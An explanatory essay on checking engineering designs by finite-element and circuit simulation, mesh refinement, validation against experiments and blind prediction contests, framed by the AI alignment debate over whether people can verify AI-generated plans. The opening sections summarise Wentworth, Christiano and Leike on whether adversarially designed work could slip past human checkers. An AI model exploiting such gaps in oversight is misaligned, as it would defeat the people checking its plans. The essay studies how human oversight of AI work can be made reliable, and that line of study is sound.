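# How engineering designs are checked by simulation, testing and certification, and whether AI-generated plans could be checked the same way

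## What checking a design means, and why engineering lies between proof and prediction

In engineering, checking a design means judging whether a proposed aircraft, bridge, chip or medical device will do what people need, usually before anyone relies on it. The product may not exist yet, or may exist only as a few prototypes. No proof on paper can establish how it will behave, because that depends on metal, weather, wear and human bodies. Engineers therefore combine calculation, computer simulation, experiments, full-scale tests, inspection and design codes based on past experience. A regulator must then approve the more dangerous products.

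AI systems now also propose designs and plans. Some proposals for safe AI, such as "open agency" and "guaranteed safe AI", require people to be able to tell whether a machine's plan is good, for many kinds of plans, even when they could not have produced it themselves. Engineering is a sensible place to study whether this is possible, since passengers, clients and regulators have long accepted designs that they could not have drawn up.

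### Finding a solution and checking one

Filling in a Sudoku grid can take an hour, but checking a full one takes a few minutes. The checker only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks holds the digits 1 to 9 once, and doesn't need to know how the solver found the answer. The AI researcher Jason Wei uses this puzzle in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* to introduce tasks that are much easier to check than to do. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a more extreme example. If two 1,000-digit prime numbers are multiplied together, recovering them from the product is practically impossible, yet a computer can confirm the right pair in a split second. This difference in difficulty between producing a solution and checking one is called the verification-generation gap.

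People who believe that the gap is general often appeal to a class of problems in the theory of computation called NP. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if a procedure can take a question *x* and a proposed solution *w* and decide whether *w* passes, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of *x*. The answer to *x* is yes exactly when some reasonably short *w* passes. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved comparably quickly, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

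But NP includes only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so it is not evidence that checking is easy in general. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), made this point in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* and gave an example where checking is harder than generating. Writing a computer program that eventually halts is trivial, but no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

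One commenter objected that the programmer in this example has offered no support for the claim. If the program came with a proof that it halts, the checker could read the proof, and send it back if it was too hard to follow. The objection is fair, and engineers already work this way. An aircraft maker who wants approval submits analyses and test results along with the drawings. But checking is still hard for the two reasons Wentworth gives. The checker has to cover every possible input, and somebody may be choosing the inputs to fool the checker. The first reason applies to the claim that a bridge is safe. That claim covers every load, wind and temperature the bridge will meet, so a single good case can't establish it, although a single bad case would refute it.

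### How good the check has to be

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, written when he was at OpenAI, Jan Leike (2022) argued that evaluation is easier than generation across most human work, and used this to support a plan to have AI systems do alignment research while people judge the results. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. His best numbers come from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that ran an experiment on its own reviewing. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet reviewing committees agreed with one another on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject.

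If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random (a round number, for illustration), they would still agree 62.5 per cent of the time, mostly on rejections. Agreement of 77 per cent is therefore better than chance, but by much less than it first appears, and two committees that agree may both have missed the same flaws. Leike himself limits the claim to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

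He also lists exceptions. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot judge what is in the bottle without laboratory equipment, and poor products flood the market. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to judge than honest work. He leaves open whether judging code is still easier than writing it if the judge isn't allowed to run it. Engineers face a similar difficulty, because they cannot test a bridge over its whole life before opening it.

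Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, answered Wentworth in the comments under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He gave the example of making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A twelve-inch pile is easy to make and easy to check. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches requires very precise instruments and a precise definition of "tall", but a customer who gets one can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a customer who cannot tell whether a program halts can ask for one where it is obvious.

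Wentworth did not think this would work against an adversary, who would look for a pile that seems tall but isn't. He replied that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If reviewers faced a death sentence for missing an error, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that on those terms nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. He added that even where finding a security hole is very hard, confirming one that someone else has found is usually easy, so AI systems can do the searching. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, makes the same argument and reports an experiment in which critiques written by a language model helped people find more flaws in text summaries.

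Another participant then raised the problem that a helper who points out faults one after another never brings anyone to conclude that no faults remain. People want that conclusion, and it is roughly what an engineer has to sign.

Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about the evidence. Wentworth held that flaws too subtle to recognise would go unnoticed even if they were common, so failing to see any is little evidence that they are rare. Christiano proposed looking at cases where the outcome reveals the flaw, for instance by attacking the software. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking programs, and found that lay people could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them. Engineering has plenty of outcomes that reveal flaws, such as bridge collapses, but when failures are rare this evidence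 comes late.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extended the dispute to household goods. He claimed that research into almost any object around his house, including the keyboard, desk, carpet and refrigerator, would turn up faults that make his life worse and that he would have paid to remove. He had not noticed these faults when buying, so the makers had no reason to fix them. In the comments he added that if a machine gave him a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was the best for his own long-term values, he could not tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values. He also argued there that if 100 workers each make one part of an expensive one-off product and it fails, a worker may never learn whether his own part was sound.

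Several commenters thought that Wentworth had changed the claim from "checking is easier than designing" to "checking is easy". They argued that anyone can tell a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one, and that a hidden fault in a refrigerator counts against the original claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the fault. This seems right, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a bridge is safe. Wentworth replied that a single property is enough to block safe delegation if survival depends on it and nobody can easily check it. An engineer should agree with him, because a passenger's safety depends on the absolute chance that the check misses something fatal, not on whether finding a crack is easier than designing the wing. Yet engineers reduce that chance largely by following Christiano's advice to ask for more evidence.

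### One beam, and the words for checking it

Suppose a timber beam holds up a floor, with a plaster ceiling below. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. The beam spans 4 metres between two walls, is 100 millimetres wide and 200 deep, and must carry 5 kilonewtons per metre, which is about the weight of half a tonne on each metre of its length.

The **specification** is the statement of what the design has to do: carry that load, in a dry house, for fifty years, without breaking.

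A **model** is a simplified description of the thing, usually a set of equations, from which an engineer can calculate its behaviour. For a uniform, springy beam that rests freely on its two supports, the greatest bending stress is

σ = 3*wL*² / (4*bh*²),

where *w* is the load per metre, *L* the span, *b* the width and *h* the depth. Here that gives 15 newtons per square millimetre. If the wood breaks at 30, the beam has twice the strength it needs, and this is the tall pile of sand: the model could be wrong by a fifth, and the timber a little worse than its grade, and the verdict would stand. The formula also disposes of Wentworth's "every input", at least for this one quantity. Stress rises in step with load, so a beam that survives the heaviest load survives all the lighter ones, and one sum settles infinitely many cases. Software gives its checkers no such help, because a tiny change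 of input can send a program down a wholly different path.

Most structures are too complicated for a formula, so engineers use finite-element analysis, in which a program divides the structure into small elements and solves approximate equations over them. **Numerical verification** means establishing that a simulation solves its equations accurately. For the beam, an engineer would check whether the program also gives 15, and whether the answer stops changing much as the elements get smaller. An inaccurate solution can lead to the loss of a large structure, as it did with the Sleipner A offshore platform.

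**Validation** means establishing how well a model represents the real system for a stated use. The same theory predicts that the middle of the beam will sag by 5*wL*⁴ / (32*Ebh*³), which is about 23 millimetres for a stiffness *E* of 11,000 newtons per square millimetre. To validate this prediction, engineers have to load real beams and measure the sag. If the beams sag by 35 millimetres after a year, the program may have solved its equations perfectly, but the equations left out the slow creep of timber under a lasting load.

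A **failure mode** is a distinct way in which a system can stop doing what is required. The beam can snap in the middle, crush where it sits on the wall, twist sideways, rot, burn, or sag until the ceiling plaster cracks. The stress calculation checks only for snapping. If the specification never mentioned the ceiling, a beam can pass with strength to spare and still sag enough to crack it. As with Wentworth's refrigerator, the design passes every check that was made, but the check that mattered was left out.

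**Certification** is a regulator's finding that a design meets stated requirements. An official approves the beam by comparing it with those requirements, so if they do not mention ceilings, the approval does not cover ceilings.

### Between proof and prediction

Mathematical proof is at one end of a scale. A reader or a computer checks each step, and if every step follows, the theorem holds in every case it covers, including cases nobody thought of. But the check covers only the statement as written, and the refrigerator proof shows how much that can differ from what somebody wanted.

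Checking a bridge or an aircraft falls between proof and prediction. The same physics governs every beam, so models carry over from one structure to another. Engineers can test parts, load a whole airframe until it breaks, and require a safety margin to allow for errors. None of this covers every case. Wei names five properties that make a task easy to check in bulk: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, the check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked. Engineers largely agree on what a good result is when they break a wing in a test hall, but the test is slow and hard to run many times at once. Simulation is faster but less accurate, because the engineer is checking a model of the wing.

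Wei also observes that work done in advance can widen the gap, as an answer key does for a mathematics contest. Building codes do the same for beams, because engineers have put what they learned from decades of experiments and collapses into tables that let someone approve a floor in minutes.

An open-ended plan, such as a social reform, lies at the far end. Suppose a city plans to subsidise rents. Whether tenants gain depends on what landlords charge afterwards, who moves in, and whether the next council keeps the scheme. All these people will respond to the plan itself, unlike the timber in an engineering design. A pilot scheme helps, but landlords may behave differently in a pilot because they know it may end. Even Leike, who is as hopeful about evaluation as anyone in this dispute, said he did not know whether we have a good system for telling what is good in economic policy. Some AI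 research is also harder to check than the rest. The essay *can we safely automate alignment research* argues that conceptual work will probably be harder to evaluate than empirical work, because having people think about it is a comparatively weak check.

A plan's place on this scale depends little on how clever it is. For example, a microchip is far more intricate than a rent subsidy but far easier to check.

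### Three uses of "verification"

"Verification" means different things in different fields. AI researchers use it for almost any judgement that an answer is good, as in "verification-generation gap". Simulation engineers use it only for checking that the program solved its equations correctly, and call comparison with a real beam "validation". Chip designers use it for showing, before manufacture, that a circuit design behaves as its specification requires, by simulating it and, for some parts, by formal proof. They call looking for defects in the finished chips "test". A beam may therefore collapse even though its simulation was verified, and a chip made from a verified design may still have manufacturing defects. The word "checking" covers all of these activities.

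### What each kind of evidence supports

Anyone who approves a floor beam or an airliner relies on several kinds of evidence because each supports a different claim. Full-scale tests and service records, in particular, can expose a failure mode that nobody had thought to list.

| Kind of evidence | In the case of the beam | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical verification | Shrink the elements until the computed stress stops changing | The program solved its equations; whether timber obeys them is a separate matter |
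| Validation experiment | Load sample beams and compare the sag with the prediction | The model fits beams and loads like those in the experiment |
| Full-scale test | Load one finished floor beyond what it must carry | That floor, in that condition, held that load |
| Structural code | Take the permitted stress and the margin from published rules | Designs of this familiar kind have mostly stood up |
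| Inspection and production testing | Look for knots, rot and wrong dimensions | The object matches the drawing |
| Certification | An official compares the submission with the requirements | The design meets the requirements somebody wrote down |
| Accident and service records | Count the floors that failed and find out why | Which failure modes got past the other checks |

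## Checking the calculation in finite-element and circuit simulation

Unlike the timber beam, a car door or a hip implant has no one-line formula for checking the stress that a finite-element program calculates. Engineers have to check in other ways whether the result is a good solution of the equations.

### From a shape to a stress

A case small enough to work by hand illustrates the method. Suppose a steel wire hangs down a shaft 1,300 metres deep (the numbers are invented). The wire weighs 10,000 newtons, has a cross-section of 100 square millimetres and has a stiffness of 200,000 newtons per square millimetre. The top of the wire carries the whole weight, so the stress there is 100 newtons per square millimetre, falling steadily to zero at the bottom.

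The analyst first describes the geometry, which here is a line, along with the material, the supports and the loads. The analyst then divides the body into a mesh of elements that meet at points called nodes. Two elements of 650 metres each are enough here, with nodes at the top, middle and bottom of the wire. Inside each element the program uses a simple pattern of movement, in this case a displacement that changes at a constant rate from one node to the next. Each element then behaves like a spring. Its stiffness *k* is the material stiffness times the wire's cross-sectional area, divided by the element's length, or about 30.8 newtons per millimetre. Each element weighs 5,000 newtons, and the program applies half of that weight to each of the element's two nodes.

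Assembly means adding up these element equations so that the forces at every node balance. If the middle node moves down by *u*₁ and the bottom node by *u*₂, the result is

2*ku*₁ − *ku*₂ = 5,000

−*ku*₁ + *ku*₂ = 2,500.

Engineers write any such set of equations as *K u* = *f*, where *u* lists the unknown displacements, *f* the loads and *K* the stiffnesses. A model of a real structure can have millions of equations in this form. For the wire, the solution is 244 millimetres at the middle and 325 millimetres at the bottom. Both values are exact, which happens only in very simple problems.

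The last step is to calculate the stresses from the displacements. The upper element has stretched by 244 millimetres over 650 metres, which gives a stress of 75, and the lower element has a stress of 25. These stresses are much less accurate than the displacements. The true stress at the top is 100, and at the middle node the computed stress jumps from 75 to 25, while the true stress there is 50.

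The same thing happens in larger models. Payen and Bathe (2011), in *The use of nodal point forces to improve element stresses*, explain that the program gets stresses from the derivatives of the displacements (how fast displacement changes from place to place), and that these derivatives approach the right answer more slowly than the displacements do. A chain of straight segments can match the height of a curve at every joint and still have the wrong slope almost everywhere. With the simplest elements, the displacement error usually shrinks with the square of the element size, but the stress error shrinks only in proportion to the element size. This matters because whether something breaks depends on the stress.

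The forces inside the mesh don't quite balance either. In a real wire, the pull on the top of any one-metre piece exceeds the pull on its bottom by the weight of the piece. In the model, the stress is constant through the upper half, so there is no difference in pull to support the weight of each metre there. According to UBC's *Finite Element Concepts* (2021), a set of university notes, the method satisfies the equations only on average within each element. Payen and Bathe point out that two kinds of balance still hold exactly on every mesh, however coarse: the forces at each node balance the applied loads, and the nodal forces on each element balance one another. They recalculate the stresses from these more reliable nodal forces, which greatly improved the stresses in all their test problems, including a plate with a hole and a tool jig.

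### Adding up the forces by hand

The quickest check compares the total load with the total force from the supports. It takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of the program. The timber beam carries 5 kilonewtons on each of its 4 metres, so the two walls together must push up with 20 kilonewtons. If the program gives 2 kilonewtons, somebody has probably misplaced a decimal point. The check also catches missing loads and loads that point the wrong way.

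A balance of forces doesn't show whether the mesh is fine enough. In the wire example, the upper spring pulls on the support with 7,500 newtons and the top node's share of the weight adds 2,500. The total is exactly 10,000, yet the highest calculated stress is a quarter too low. ESRD's *Equilibrium of nodal forces in the h- and p-versions of the FEM* argues that the balance of nodal forces is built into the method and is unrelated to the quality of the solution. ESRD had a reason to argue this, since users were asking why its program, StressCheck, didn't report nodal forces, but the wire example supports the claim.

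Hand calculation is more useful when the engineer works out the force across one wall or joint and compares it with the computed stresses there. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, recommends this check. The exercise concerns the Sleipner A platform, for which an analysis gave shear forces about 45 per cent too low.

### Testing the program with an answer chosen in advance

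Roy's *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (2004) divides numerical verification into two tasks. Code verification checks the program for mistakes. Solution verification estimates the error in a particular calculation, and engineers have to repeat it whenever the calculation changes substantially.

A program can be tested on problems with known answers, but these are few and mostly too simple. Roy gives the example of fluid between two plates, one of them sliding. A program could pass this test even with a mistake in its term for friction within the fluid. That term depends on how the graph of speed across the gap curves, and here the graph is a straight line, so the term is zero everywhere.

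The method of manufactured solutions gets round this by starting from the answer. For example, the displacement *u* at position *x* of a wire fixed at both ends obeys −*EAu*″ = *w*, where *E* is the stiffness, *A* the area, *w* the load per metre and *u*″ the second derivative of *u*. The tester picks a displacement, say *u* = sin(π*x*/*L*) for a wire of length *L*. Differentiating twice gives the load that would produce it: *w* = *EA*(π/*L*)² sin(π*x*/*L*). The tester gives the program that load and compares its displacements with the sine curve. The load doesn't have to be realistic, because the test checks only the mathematics. Because differentiating is easy even when solving the equation is hard, the tester can make as many hard problems with known answers as anyone wants, just as multiplying two primes makes a factoring problem with a known answer.

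Theory also predicts how fast the error should fall as the elements shrink, which makes the test much stricter. Roy ranks checking whether the error falls at the predicted rate as the strongest code check, and asking an expert whether the output looks right as the weakest.

Aycock, Rebelo and Craven (2019), in *Method of Manufactured Solutions Code Verification of Elastostatic Solid Mechanics Problems*, used this method to check Abaqus, a commercial finite-element program, without access to its source code. Two of them worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medical devices, and the third had once worked for the maker of Abaqus. They chose a wavy displacement inside a cube, worked out the loads that would produce it under three material laws, and ran five meshes with 4 to 64 elements along each side. In theory, halving the element size should divide the displacement error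 by four, which is called second-order convergence. In the main results, the observed order between the two finest meshes was between 1.96 and 2.02.

They then deliberately paired one material law with the loads for another. The two sets of loads differ by about 1 per cent at most. On the coarser meshes, the observed orders of convergence looked normal, at 2.52 and then 2.02. With further refinement, the order fell to 1.82 and then 1.11 because the program was converging to a solution slightly different from the chosen one. An expert looking at coloured stress plots would probably not have noticed the mismatch.

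Customers can therefore test a program whose source code they cannot read. But the evidence covers only the options that somebody tried. Aycock and colleagues limit their finding to one version of the software, one computer set-up and those three material laws. A simulation in which two parts touch would need new tests. Vendors cannot try every combination of options, and a customer who finds a fault can only report it and hope the vendor fixes it.

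### Refining the mesh

The wire shows that a faultless program can still give a bad answer on a coarse mesh. The gap between the computed answer and the exact solution of the equations is called the discretisation error. If the solution is smooth and the elements are small enough, it behaves as *Chᵖ*, where *h* is the element size, *p* is the order and *C* is a constant that depends on the problem. The engineer usually knows neither *C* nor the exact answer *F*. But three meshes, with elements of size *h*, 2*h* and 4*h*, give three results:

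*f*₁ = *F* + *Chᵖ*

*f*₂ = *F* + 2*ᵖChᵖ*

*f*₃ = *F* + 4*ᵖChᵖ*.

Subtracting neighbouring lines removes *F*, and dividing one difference by the other removes *C* as well:

(*f*₃ − *f*₂) / (*f*₂ − *f*₁) = 2*ᵖ*.

This gives the order. Putting it back into the first two lines gives

*F* = *f*₁ + (*f*₁ − *f*₂) / (2*ᵖ* − 1).

The procedure is called Richardson extrapolation. Roy recounts that Richardson used it, with an assumed order of accuracy, to improve the stresses he had calculated by hand for a masonry dam.

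Suppose the highest calculated stress in a bracket is 80, then 90, then 95 as the element size is halved twice. The differences are 10 and 5, and their ratio is 2, so the order of convergence is 1. The extrapolated stress is 95 + 5/1 = 100. For the wire, the highest stress with two, four and eight elements is 75, 87.5 and 93.75. The order is again 1, and extrapolation gives exactly 100, which we know is correct in this case.

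An engineer needs to know more than the last change to estimate the remaining error. In the bracket, both were 5, but with an order of 2 the remaining error would have been a third of the last change. Roy calculates that a difference of 5 per cent between two meshes can mean an error of 0.71 per cent or 9.1 per cent, depending on the order and on how much finer the second mesh is.

The formula finds three unknowns from three numbers, so whenever the results keep moving in the same direction it fits them perfectly, whether or not the error behaves as *Chᵖ*. A fourth mesh can test whether the error does behave that way. For the bracket it should give 97.5, and if it gives 99 or 96, the extrapolation to 100 is no longer justified. Roy adds that even in good conditions the true error is as likely to be larger than the estimate as smaller. Patrick Roache, who wrote a standard book on the subject,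 therefore recommends multiplying the estimate by 1.25 if three meshes show the expected order, and by 3 if there are only two meshes and the engineer has to assume the order. For the bracket, the smaller multiplier gives 95 plus or minus 6.25.

Practical results match theory a little less closely. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, uses the air intake of a supersonic aircraft as an example. Three meshes gave values of 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050 for the fraction of the pressure that remains after the intake. The observed order of convergence is 1.79, compared with a theoretical order of 2, and the tutorial attributes the difference to factors such as shock waves and uneven meshes. The extrapolated value is 0.9713, with an error band of about 0.1 per cent.

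### Why a sharp inward corner never settles

Refinement fails if the exact answer is infinite. This happens at a perfectly sharp inward corner, such as the inside of an L-shaped bracket. *Stress Singularities Resulting From Various Boundary Conditions in Angular Corners of Plates* (1952) showed that the stress at a corner may be infinite if the material fills more than 180 degrees around it.

In the L-shaped body that engineers use as a benchmark, displacement near the corner grows as *r* to the power 0.544, where *r* is the distance from the corner's tip. Stress depends on the derivative of displacement, so it varies as *r* to the power −0.456. Halving the element size lets the program calculate stress twice as close to the tip, where the stress is 2 to the power 0.456, or about 1.37, times as high. Repeated halving therefore raises a computed peak of 100 to roughly 137, then 188, then 258,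 by a larger step each time. The three-mesh formula applied to 100, 137 and 188 gives a negative order and an extrapolated stress of nearly zero, which should at least make the engineer suspicious.

This is deceptive because the solution as a whole keeps improving. Szabó notes in *Why Worry About Singularities* that the average error over the body can be negligible while the error in the highest stress is infinite. He tells of a senior developer of finite-element software who heard a mathematician lecture on such corners and remarked, "We never see them." In a sense the developer was right, because every mesh gives a finite number for the stress. For this reason, Sinclair, Beisheim and Kardak (2019) insist in *On the Detection of Stress Singularities in Finite Element Analysis* that engineers must reject those numbers.

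Putting small elements only near the corner makes the overall error fall faster as unknowns are added, although no mesh can make the peak there finite. In a test on a simpler equation, *An Adaptive Finite Element Method Based on Generalized Barycentric Coordinates* (2026) found that the error fell roughly as *N* to the power −1/3 with uniform refinement and −1/2 with adaptive refinement, where *N* is the number of unknowns. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes about 1,000 times as many unknowns with uniform refinement, but only about 100 times as many with adaptive refinement.

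When the calculated stress at a sharp corner keeps rising as the mesh is refined, the engineer can model the slight rounding that real corners have, so that the peak stress converges to a finite value. The engineer can also evaluate the stress a short distance from the corner instead. In an example in COMSOL's *Singularities in Finite Element Models*, the corner stress varied by a factor of two over five meshes, while the stress along a line a short distance away hardly changed.

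### Simulating a circuit

Chip designers have a similar problem, since they cannot easily rewire a chip after manufacture. They simulate the electrical behaviour of small circuits with programs descended from SPICE, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in the early 1970s. The designer lists the components and which terminals connect. The current flowing into each connection point, or node, must equal the current flowing out, so the program looks for voltages that make this true at every node.

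Transistors and diodes make this hard, because their current doesn't rise in proportion to voltage. Take a 1-volt supply that feeds a diode through a resistor of 1,000 ohms, and suppose the diode passes a current of 10⁻¹⁴ × (exp(*V*/0.025) − 1) amperes at voltage *V*. The currents balance when

(1 − *V*)/1,000 = 10⁻¹⁴ × (exp(*V*/0.025) − 1).

The equation can't be solved for *V* using ordinary functions, so the program uses Newton iteration. It guesses a voltage, replaces the diode's curve with its tangent there, and solves the resulting easier equation to get its next guess. From a first guess of 0.65 volts, it gets 0.630, 0.616, 0.6103 and then 0.6097. At 0.6097 volts, the two currents are each about 0.39 milliamperes and differ by less than one part in a thousand.

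Roy warns that in iterative methods generally, a small change between guesses can be misleading, because progress may only have slowed. It is better to put the latest guess back into the equations and see how much is left over. In a circuit, the leftover is the current that fails to balance at a node, which an engineer can interpret. Even when the currents balance, the designer has to check which solution the program has found, because the equations can have more than one. A memory cell, for example, is built to rest in either of two states, but its equations also hold at an unstable point between them, where a real cell would not stay.

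To simulate how a circuit changes over time, the program advances in short steps. A capacitor's current depends on how fast its voltage is changing, so the program approximates that rate from the difference between steps and runs the Newton iteration again at each step. Steps that are too long can smear out a fast signal. Many programs shorten their steps automatically when they estimate that the error is too large. As with mesh refinement, a designer can also check the result by tightening the limits and seeing whether the waveform changes.

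The chip factory gives its customers models of how its transistors behave, for use in circuit simulation. To build them, it makes test transistors of various sizes, measures their currents at many voltages and temperatures, and fits a set of equations to the results. The equations often have more than a hundred adjustable numbers.

No two transistors come out the same, so one simulation with typical values is not enough to check a design. Designers repeat the simulation with all the transistors set to the fast or slow extreme of what the factory produces, and combine these settings with high and low supply voltages and temperatures. Five process settings, three voltages and three temperatures make 45 runs. These runs treat all transistors of one type as equally fast or slow, but some circuits fail because two neighbouring transistors that should match do not. To catch these failures, designers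 also repeat the simulation many times with each transistor's properties drawn at random.

Random samples are weak evidence about rare failures. If 1,000 runs all succeed, the designer can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such circuits would fail. That may be good enough for an amplifier, but a memory chip with millions of cells needs a far lower failure rate per cell, and showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a failure. Designers therefore concentrate the samples on extreme values, then correct the failure count for that bias. The result still depends on whether the assumed distribution of values is right.

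### Two grounds for trust

The equations a structural engineer uses hold for a body of any shape, and for ordinary steel they require only a few measured constants. But the engineer must still simplify each new structure and choose a mesh, and much of the risk lies in those decisions, such as whether to treat a bolted joint as rigid.

A circuit simulation contains the same components as the design, so there is usually no spatial mesh to refine. In a real circuit, the currents at a node also balance almost exactly, whereas the stresses in a simulated finite element balance only on average. The weak point is the transistor model, which is fitted to measurements and may be badly wrong outside the range that the factory measured. It is dependable mainly because the factory makes the same few kinds of transistor in enormous numbers and tells designers to use only those, whereas bridge builders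 have far fewer copies of a joint to measure. Circuit simulation can also miss effects that are not in the component list, such as unintended capacitance between neighbouring wires, so designers estimate these from the layout and add them.

Checking AI-generated plans in other fields by simulation would similarly require either equations that hold for every plan or parts so standard that somebody has already measured them, and a plan such as a rent subsidy has neither.

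### Solved equations and right equations

The checks on meshes, iterations and time steps are part of numerical verification. They can give very strong evidence that a program has solved its equations to within, say, 1 per cent.

It isn't always obvious which equations those are. Aycock and colleagues failed in their first attempt at the simplest of their three cases because of their own mistake. They had worked out the loads from the textbook equations, but when they read the documentation more closely, they found that Abaqus makes a further approximation when deformations are small. They conclude that users of commercial software must first ask "what equations are being solved?"

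Refining the mesh cannot show that the equations describe the real object, even when the equations are well known. The NPARC Alliance distinguishes a result that converges as the mesh gets finer from one that approaches the true value. If creep makes the timber beam sag further than the model predicts, a finer mesh brings the computed sag closer to the model's exact solution, which is still too small.

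## Comparing simulations with experiments

Only measuring the timber beam can show that it sags further than a well-converged calculation predicts. But an analyst can adjust a model until it fits the measurement, and measurements have errors too.

### Testing a model and tuning it

In a validation experiment, engineers measure the model's inputs as well as the result it predicts. For the beam, the inputs are its dimensions, the stiffness of that piece of timber, the load and any movement of the supports. Engineers also estimate how far off each reading could be. Most of this is unnecessary in a test that only checks whether the floor holds.

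Tuning, or calibration, means changing numbers in a model until it reproduces a known measurement. Suppose the 4-metre beam sags by 25 millimetres when first loaded, while the formula gives 22.7 (the numbers are again invented). Lowering the assumed stiffness from 11,000 to 10,000 newtons per square millimetre makes the formula give 25. But perhaps the timber was as stiff as first assumed, and the other 2.3 millimetres came from the supports sinking. For a 2-metre beam with the same load per metre, the tuned formula gives 1.6 millimetres, because bending sag falls by a factor of 16. The supports carry half the load and sink half as far, so the real sag is about 2.6 millimetres and the tuned formula's result is about 40 per cent too low.

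For this reason Roache (2008), in *Validation*, insists that calibration is not validation. He accepts that modellers often have to tune a model, but says they should then test it against data they did not use for tuning. In its handbook for models and simulations, NASA (2026) similarly advises tuning on part of the data and keeping the rest for checking. NASA warns that a flight simulation may need hundreds of adjustments, and that an adjustment that improves the match in one scenario can worsen it in another.

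Holding back some data to check a model helps only if those data differ enough from the data used to tune it. If the engineer had tested ten 4-metre beams, tuned the model on five and checked it on the other five, the check would have missed the wrong stiffness.

### How large is the model's error?

A standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, V&V 20, gives a method for estimating the error. The organisers of the Workshop on CFD Uncertainty Analysis (2008), a meeting in Lisbon on the simulation of fluid flow, wrote a simplified version for participants. If *S* is the simulated value and *D* the measured one, the comparison error is

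*E* = *S* − *D*.

Neither number is exactly the true value *T*. The simulation is off by the error *m* of the model itself, a numerical error *e*₁ (from the mesh, for example) and an error *e*₂ from wrong input values. The measurement is off by *e*₃. So

*S* = *T* + *m* + *e*₁ + *e*₂ and *D* = *T* + *e*₃.

Subtracting removes the unknown true value:

*E* = *m* + *e*₁ + *e*₂ − *e*₃.

The engineer wants to know *m*. The other three errors are also unknown, but the engineer can estimate a range for each that should contain it about 95 per cent of the time. Mesh refinement gives the numerical uncertainty *U*₁, varying the inputs gives the input uncertainty *U*₂, and the quality of the instruments and procedure gives the measurement uncertainty *U*₃. Together they make up the validation uncertainty:

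*U* = √(*U*₁² + *U*₂² + *U*₃²).

Engineers add the squares of the uncertainties because independent errors rarely all reach their extremes in the same direction. If the same uncertain quantity affects both the simulation and the measurement, the errors are not independent and the engineer needs a more complicated calculation.

Suppose *S* is 105 and *D* is 100, with uncertainties of 2, 3 and 2. The comparison error is 5 and the validation uncertainty is √17, or about 4.1. The model error therefore lies between about 0.9 and 9.1, with roughly 95 per cent confidence. The model probably gives too high a value, but the engineer cannot tell by how much within that range.

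The workshop's rule of thumb covers clearer cases. If *E* is much larger than *U*, the model error is probably close to *E*, and the modeller can try to reduce it. If *E* is no larger than *U*, the model error can't be distinguished from the noise, which is easily mistaken for success. A less precise experiment increases *U*, which makes errors in the model harder to detect without making the model more accurate. If the measurement in the example had an uncertainty of 10 instead of 2, *U* would be 10.6. The difference of 5 would be well within it, but the model error could be anything from −5.6 to 15.6.

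Engineers disagree about whether validation should include a pass mark. NASA wants the criteria fixed before the comparison starts, so that a tight budget or schedule doesn't influence what counts as good enough. Roache would keep estimating the error separate from judging whether it is acceptable, since 5 per cent agreement may suit one project and not another. *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2020) confirms that the standard keeps them separate, estimating the model error at one specified set of conditions with no pass or fail. The two positions are compatible, because a project can set its limit in advance and still report the error separately, so that the next project can apply its own limit. In the example, a limit of 10 would accept the model, while a limit of 5 would leave the matter undecided.

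### Predicting before anyone has seen the answer

Another way to test simulations is to give many teams the same problem. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics does this in its Drag Prediction Workshops, for aircraft at cruise, and its High-Lift Prediction Workshops, for wings with flaps and slats extended. Both series have used NASA's Common Research Model extensively, a shape that resembles a real airliner (Bekemeyer, Geisbauer et al., *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group*). When teams get different answers for the same shape in the same conditions, at most one of them is right. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because they may all use the same approximation for turbulence.

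A blind contest also prevents teams from tuning their simulations to match the experimental result. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, has held four such contests on how metal tears. The organisers give the teams drawings and some test results for the metal, and the teams predict how a part of unfamiliar shape will fail.

In the first contest, in 2012, thirteen teams studied a flat piece of stainless steel with a notch and three holes. They had to predict the load and notch opening when a crack first appeared, and which holes the crack would run through. At the main laboratory, the crack took one path in nine specimens and another in the tenth, which was the only one with its holes placed within the tolerance on the drawing. Every team had predicted one of the two paths. If the organisers had tested only one specimen, a machining difference of a few hundredths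 of a millimetre could have determined which teams' predictions matched the result. Only one team predicted all the requested loads and openings within the scatter of the measurements, and it still missed a long stretch of the load curve.

Fourteen teams entered the second contest, in 2014, which involved a titanium-alloy sheet loaded slowly and then faster. Three laboratories did the tests. Boyce, of Sandia, reports that teams made inconsistent assumptions about how the sheet was held and loaded, and that models needed to include the heat metal generates when it deforms quickly. Teams also had trouble calibrating their models from the limited data that engineers usually have.

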